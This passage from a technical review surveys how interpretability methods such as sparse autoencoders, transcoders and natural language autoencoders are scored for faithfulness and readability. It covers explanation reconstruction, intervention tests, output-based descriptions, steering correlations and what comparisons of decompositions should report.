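| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible dog will call real dogs cats. To do well on the test, it has to learn the invisible changes instead, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

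Ilyas and colleagues conclude that when a model relies on features people can't see, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods that force explanations to look natural may hide what the model uses. They propose training the model to rely on features people can see instead.

Other researchers dispute how far this goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because features as useful as ordinary ones should also be enough for learning good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from attacks that exploit blind spots in one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that the second kind exists, and the accuracy in the last row of the table still needs an explanation. But their experiment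 did not decompose a network. It shows that classifiers can use patterns people don't notice, but it doesn't show that a faithful unit for such a pattern would get a low score.

### A wrong decomposition or an unfamiliar concept

A unit may be unreadable because the decomposition is at fault. Line breaking supports this view, because researchers could replace fragments with a simpler description once they found the curve. So does modular addition, where a change of coordinates made the neurons readable. The opposing view is that there is no reason to expect networks to compute in human concepts, and the relabelled images support it. Bushnaq and colleagues partly agree with both views. They take readable roles as an encouraging sign that they have found specialised parts, but they also want to learn the form of the computation from the network rather than guess it in advance.

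Before choosing between these views, researchers should check whether the test itself caused the low score. They can keep the unit unchanged and tell the judge where each snippet came from, or try the unit on artificial text. If the score rises, as it presumably would for q:149, neither the decomposition nor an unfamiliar concept was the problem.

If the unit remains unreadable, the decomposition can be compared with others of the same network that do equally well on the same strict test of faithfulness. If one of those is readable, that would suggest the first decomposition divided the network badly. If different methods and random starts keep producing the same unreadable unit, it is more likely to be part of the network than a product of the method. The retrained SAEs for Gemma are only a partial version of this test, because they show that the dense part of the activations matters but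 don't show that the individual directions are right.

Researchers could also compare an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist small changes to its input images. If equally faithful decompositions gave readable units only for the resistant one, the difference would come from what the networks had learned, not from the decomposition method.

Networks with known mechanisms allow a more direct test. Researchers could give the modular addition network's true directions to a standard judge that sees only lists of numbers. Low scores would show that even a correct decomposition can fail the usual test, although humans can easily read its units after a Fourier transform.

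Showing that no readable description exists is much harder. Before anyone tried a Fourier transform, the modular addition network would have looked like good evidence for alien concepts. Likewise, people can't see the patterns in the relabelled images by looking at the pictures, but a better tool might make those patterns understandable.

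## Scoring explanations by what they predict about the network

Most of the tests described so far measure either how closely a decomposition matches the network or how readable its units are. A decomposition can do well on both even if the readable descriptions account for little of what the network does. Some researchers therefore test both together by using the descriptions to predict something about the network and checking whether the prediction is right.

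### Running the network on explanations

Explanation reconstruction replaces each unit's real activity with the activity that its explanation predicts. Gao and colleagues proposed it in 2024 to find out how much performance a model would lose if it kept only the parts that people can interpret. For an SAE, the steps are:

1. Write an explanation of each latent.
2. At every token, use the explanation alone to predict the latent's strength, *s*.
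3. Multiply the prediction by a constant, *c*, to bring it to the scale of the real strength, *a*.
4. Add up the latents' directions at these strengths and put the result in place of the original activations.
5. Measure the model's prediction loss.

The constant for each latent is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

This value makes the average squared error, 𝔼[(*a* − *cs*)²], as small as possible. (The paper's text has the scaling minimise "variance explained", which must be a slip.)

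An explanation can be precise and still score badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a latent for chemical elements is active at strength 4 on 100 of 10,000 tokens. Its explanation is "the word *gold*", which fits 20 of those 100 tokens and no others. If *s* is 1 where the explanation fits and 0 elsewhere, *c* is (20 × 4)/20 = 4. The predicted strength is right on the 20 tokens but 0 on the other 80. If the model's loss on the 100 tokens is 2 with the latent working and 5 without it, the explanation gives an average loss of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4. It recovers only a fifth of the lost performance, even though it never predicts activity where there is none.

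Explanations that are too broad fail differently. The table compares four explanations of the same invented latent. The detection scores are AUCs, so chance is 0.5.

| Explanation | Tokens it fits | Active tokens among them | *c* | Detection | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *gold*" | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0.60 | 20% |
| "chemical elements" | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1.00 | 100% |
| "chemical substances" | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 | 50% |
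| "nouns" | 2,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 5% |

When predictions are yes-or-no and activation strength is constant, the share of squared error removed equals precision times recall. The explanation "nouns" gets a detection score of 0.90 because it covers every active token and excludes most of the others. But it is wrong 19 times out of 20 when it predicts activity, so its best scale is close to zero and it removes only 5% of the squared error.

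Errors also compound across latents. If a prediction depends on five latents, and each explanation independently catches half of its latent's activity, the explanations catch all five only about 3% of the time.

Having a language model predict every latent at every token takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used simple token patterns as explanations. They took text that activates a latent, found the shortest run of tokens that still activated it, and marked any token they could replace as a wildcard. On GPT-2 small, these patterns preserved more of the model's performance than a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. Larger and sparser SAEs gave a lower loss.

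Sparser SAEs did better on this combined measure, even though denser SAEs (those with a higher L0) usually have a lower loss when the latents keep their real activity. The denser SAEs' lower readability outweighed their better fit. However, token patterns can express only simple meanings, so the result may not hold for explanations in English.

### English explanations in place of an encoder

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried the test with English explanations. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They then gave Llama 3 8B each explanation along with a text, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the latent should be active on the last token. This took 327 million predictions for 10,000 texts.

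The ratings were far too high on average, so the researchers adjusted them to match the distribution of each latent's real strengths. Even then, replacing all the latents with the adjusted ratings raised the loss about as much as setting the layer's output to zero. The rewritten model predicted text about as well as a version of Pythia trained on 10% to 15% of the data. The transcoder with its real activity matched a version trained on about 25%, so the explanations and the transcoder each caused part of the damage. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

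The main problem was false alarms. At any token, 32,736 latents are inactive. If the judge wrongly activates 1% of them, that makes about 327 false alarms, ten times the number of latents that should be active. The judge would have to be right about 99.9% of inactive latents to keep false alarms from outnumbering the truly active ones. Paulo and Belrose measured about 80%, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Adjusting the ratings removed most of these but also turned off many latents that the judge had correctly activated.

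An ordinary detection test would miss this problem, because 99% accuracy on inactive texts would look almost perfect. But part of the failure may come from the judge and the adjustment rather than the explanations. The judge, Llama 3 8B, is much weaker than current models, and the rewritten model did beat zeroing when the adjustment used the latents' real distribution instead of an estimate.

A report of explanation reconstruction should separate the two sources of damage:

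$$L_{\text{expl}} - L_{\text{orig}} = (L_{\text{dec}} - L_{\text{orig}}) + (L_{\text{expl}} - L_{\text{dec}})$$

*L*<sub>orig</sub> is the original model's loss, *L*<sub>dec</sub> is the loss with the decomposition's real activity, and *L*<sub>expl</sub> is the loss with predicted activity. The first bracket is the decomposition's error, and the second is the loss added by relying on the explanations. Neither measures mechanistic faithfulness, so Olah's latent for one repeated data point would score well on both.

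### When the explainer and the reader train together

Reconstructing an activation from its explanation is a weaker test of the explanation if the model doing the reconstruction was trained on such explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The researchers note that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. To keep it readable, they started training from summaries written by Claude and penalised departures from that style.

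*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, on Qwen2.5-7B, a pair whose starting descriptions were deliberately false explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair trained normally. But a judge rated only 0.7% of the first pair's claims about the text as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal pair. Probably one reason the first pair still explained so much variance is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. A pair trained only on the final paragraph, which describes that token, explained 67%.

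*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. The token patterns and Llama's ratings are less open to this objection because neither method involved training a reader to decode the explanations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses two helpful controls for jointly trained pairs. One compares each rebuilt vector with the wrong activations to find the chance level, and the other rebuilds the vectors with an independently trained reader.

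Researchers can also edit an explanation and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an explanation's references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two vectors. The model's rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time.

### Intervention tests

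In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first checked whether the explanations predicted the neurons' activity. They sampled 300 neurons from about 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they generated sentences containing words that fit the explanation and collected other sentences that activated the neuron.

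The neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their explanations. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was inactive on *Thursday* in one sentence. The explanations fit 50% of the text that activated the neurons. Among these high-scoring neurons, the original simulation score had a correlation of only −0.1 with performance on the new test.

The second test asks whether the model uses the neuron as its explanation implies. Suppose the explanation is "years". The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers run the first prompt but give the neuron the value it had on the second. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of *N* prompt pairs for which this works:

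$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)\big]$$

*M*(*s*) is the model's answer to the second prompt, *s*. The other term is the model's answer to the first prompt, *b*, when neuron *a* is set to the value it has on *s*.

Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron was enough, so they changed groups of neurons with related explanations. The tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. They compared neurons chosen by explanation score with two groups of the same size, one chosen at random and one chosen because its activity tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as the random ones. Only the neurons for numbers did better, and they still did much worse than the neurons chosen by activity.

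That last group had an advantage because the researchers chose it using the test prompts. Still, its success shows that the layers contained neurons with the right effects, which the explanations failed to identify. The test also assumes that an explanation describes information the model passes on, so a correct explanation of what activates a neuron could fail if the chosen task does not use that neuron.

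### Describing a unit by its effects

It makes sense to look at a unit's effect when writing an explanation that is supposed to account for it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

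They tried two output-based methods. Vocabulary projection finds the tokens that a unit's direction *v* promotes most, using the matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* that turns the model's final activations into token scores:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Token change amplifies the unit on 32 random texts and records which token scores change most. For both token change and vocabulary projection, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description. For all the MLP units in Gemma 2 2B, vocabulary projection took about 140 times less computation than collecting activating text, and token change took about 390 times less.

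The researchers scored every description on two tests. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce more activity on average. It fails if none of the ten activates the unit, so scores can fall well below 50%. For the output test, the model being studied continues three open-ended prompts with the unit amplified, then repeats this for two random units. A judge reads the description and picks the matching set of texts from the three, so a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right.

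The table shows pass rates for SAE latents, with the input test first and the output test second. The 95% intervals are at most ±3 points.

| Basis of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP (%) | GPT-2 small, residual stream (%) | GPT-2 small, MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
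| All three sources | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

Descriptions based on activating text are much better than output-based descriptions on the input test, which measures how well they predict what activates a latent. Output-based descriptions have at most a small advantage on the output test here, although it is clearer for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, where they score 55% to 57%, compared with 49% for descriptions based on activating text. Combining the two sources helps most on the input test.

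Output-based descriptions can also help find text that activates latents that seem never to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that such latents promote and suppress in Gemma 2 2B, and the prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream. Interpretability studies that exclude "dead" latents may therefore leave out working ones.

The output test is a limited test of faithfulness. It amplifies a unit beyond its normal role, and adding almost any direction to a model's activations changes the output in some way. A description can predict that change correctly even if the decomposition has divided the network's computation wrongly.

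### Do more interpretable SAEs steer models better?

If interpretability scores reflected how units affect the model, SAEs with higher scores should be better for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this in 2025 on 90 SAEs for three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). The SAEs covered five designs and six sparsity levels, and each had about 16,000 latents.

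The researchers measured interpretability with SAEBench's detection score. For steering, they amplified 100 latents per SAE while the model followed instructions. A judge rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the latent's concept (*C*), followed the instruction (*I*) and read as fluent text (*F*):

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A response that fails on any of the three scores 0. The researchers then compared the SAEs two at a time using Kendall's rank correlation:

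$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over all 4,005 pairs, the correlation was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE would steer better in about 65% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The relationship depended on sparsity:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
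| Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

The average correlation at matched sparsity was 0.165, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Part of the overall relationship may therefore come from sparsity, if sparser SAEs are both easier to interpret and better for steering. But each column covers only 15 SAEs, and the correlation at an L0 of 50 is fairly strong.

Many latents are poor for steering, so the researchers next selected those that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents and kept the best one for each SAE.

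After selection, they report a correlation of −0.069 (−0.202 to 0.067) and conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering latents. But this correlation is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its steering score. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the second steers better both before and after selection, but it gains 100% while the first gains 200%. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but leaves open whether it still predicts how well the selected latents steer.

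### What a comparison of two decompositions should report

No measure in this section fully tests both properties, so a convincing comparison of two decompositions should report results from several measures on the same network.

| What to report | Objection it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A strict faithfulness test | The units may reproduce the output without the network's own steps | Many runs of the network |
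| At least two interpretability scores over repeated draws | The difference may come from the scoring task or the choice of texts | Calls to a judge |
| A random baseline | The units may be readable without reflecting what the network learned | Extra training runs |
| Matched sparsity | One method's units may be easier to label only because they are active less often | A training run for each L0 |
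| The share of behaviour that the rated units cover | The readable units may do little of the work | Runs of the network, plus predictions from explanations for the strictest version |

Adversarial ablation can serve as the strict test for a parameter decomposition. A search of 320 steps over 128 texts of 512 tokens processes about 21 million tokens, which is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. The same search does not suit SAEs or transcoders, because their inactive latents contribute nothing. To compare different families of methods, researchers could change activations in the original and rebuilt networks and compare the effects, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

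Interpretability scores take less compute. Scoring 500 units from each of two decompositions on two tests with five draws requires 10,000 unit scores. Intruder detection is a good choice for one test because it agrees well with human judgments and needs no written explanations of the units. The other test should use explanations, since readers will rely on them. For SAEs, *CE-Bench* provides an additional check that takes little compute and needs no language-model judge, whose answers can vary between runs. It compares latents' activity on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. Its rankings correlate with SAEBench's at 0.71, or 0.55 without its sparsity penalty.

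Training will probably take the most compute. Two methods at three levels of sparsity need six training runs, and a random baseline for each brings the total to 12. Using three random seeds raises it to 36. Researchers with less compute could train the baselines at only one level of sparsity, which reduces the total to eight runs per seed.

To measure coverage, researchers can sample units in proportion to how often they are active. The readable share of the sample then estimates the share of total activity that comes from readable units. Researchers should also run the network without any skip connection, remainder or other unrated part, and report how much the loss rises. A stricter check is to replace the activity of the rated units with predictions from their explanations. For 500 units and 10,000 texts, this takes 5 million predictions per decomposition, compared with the 327 million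 that Paulo and Belrose needed for a whole transcoder.
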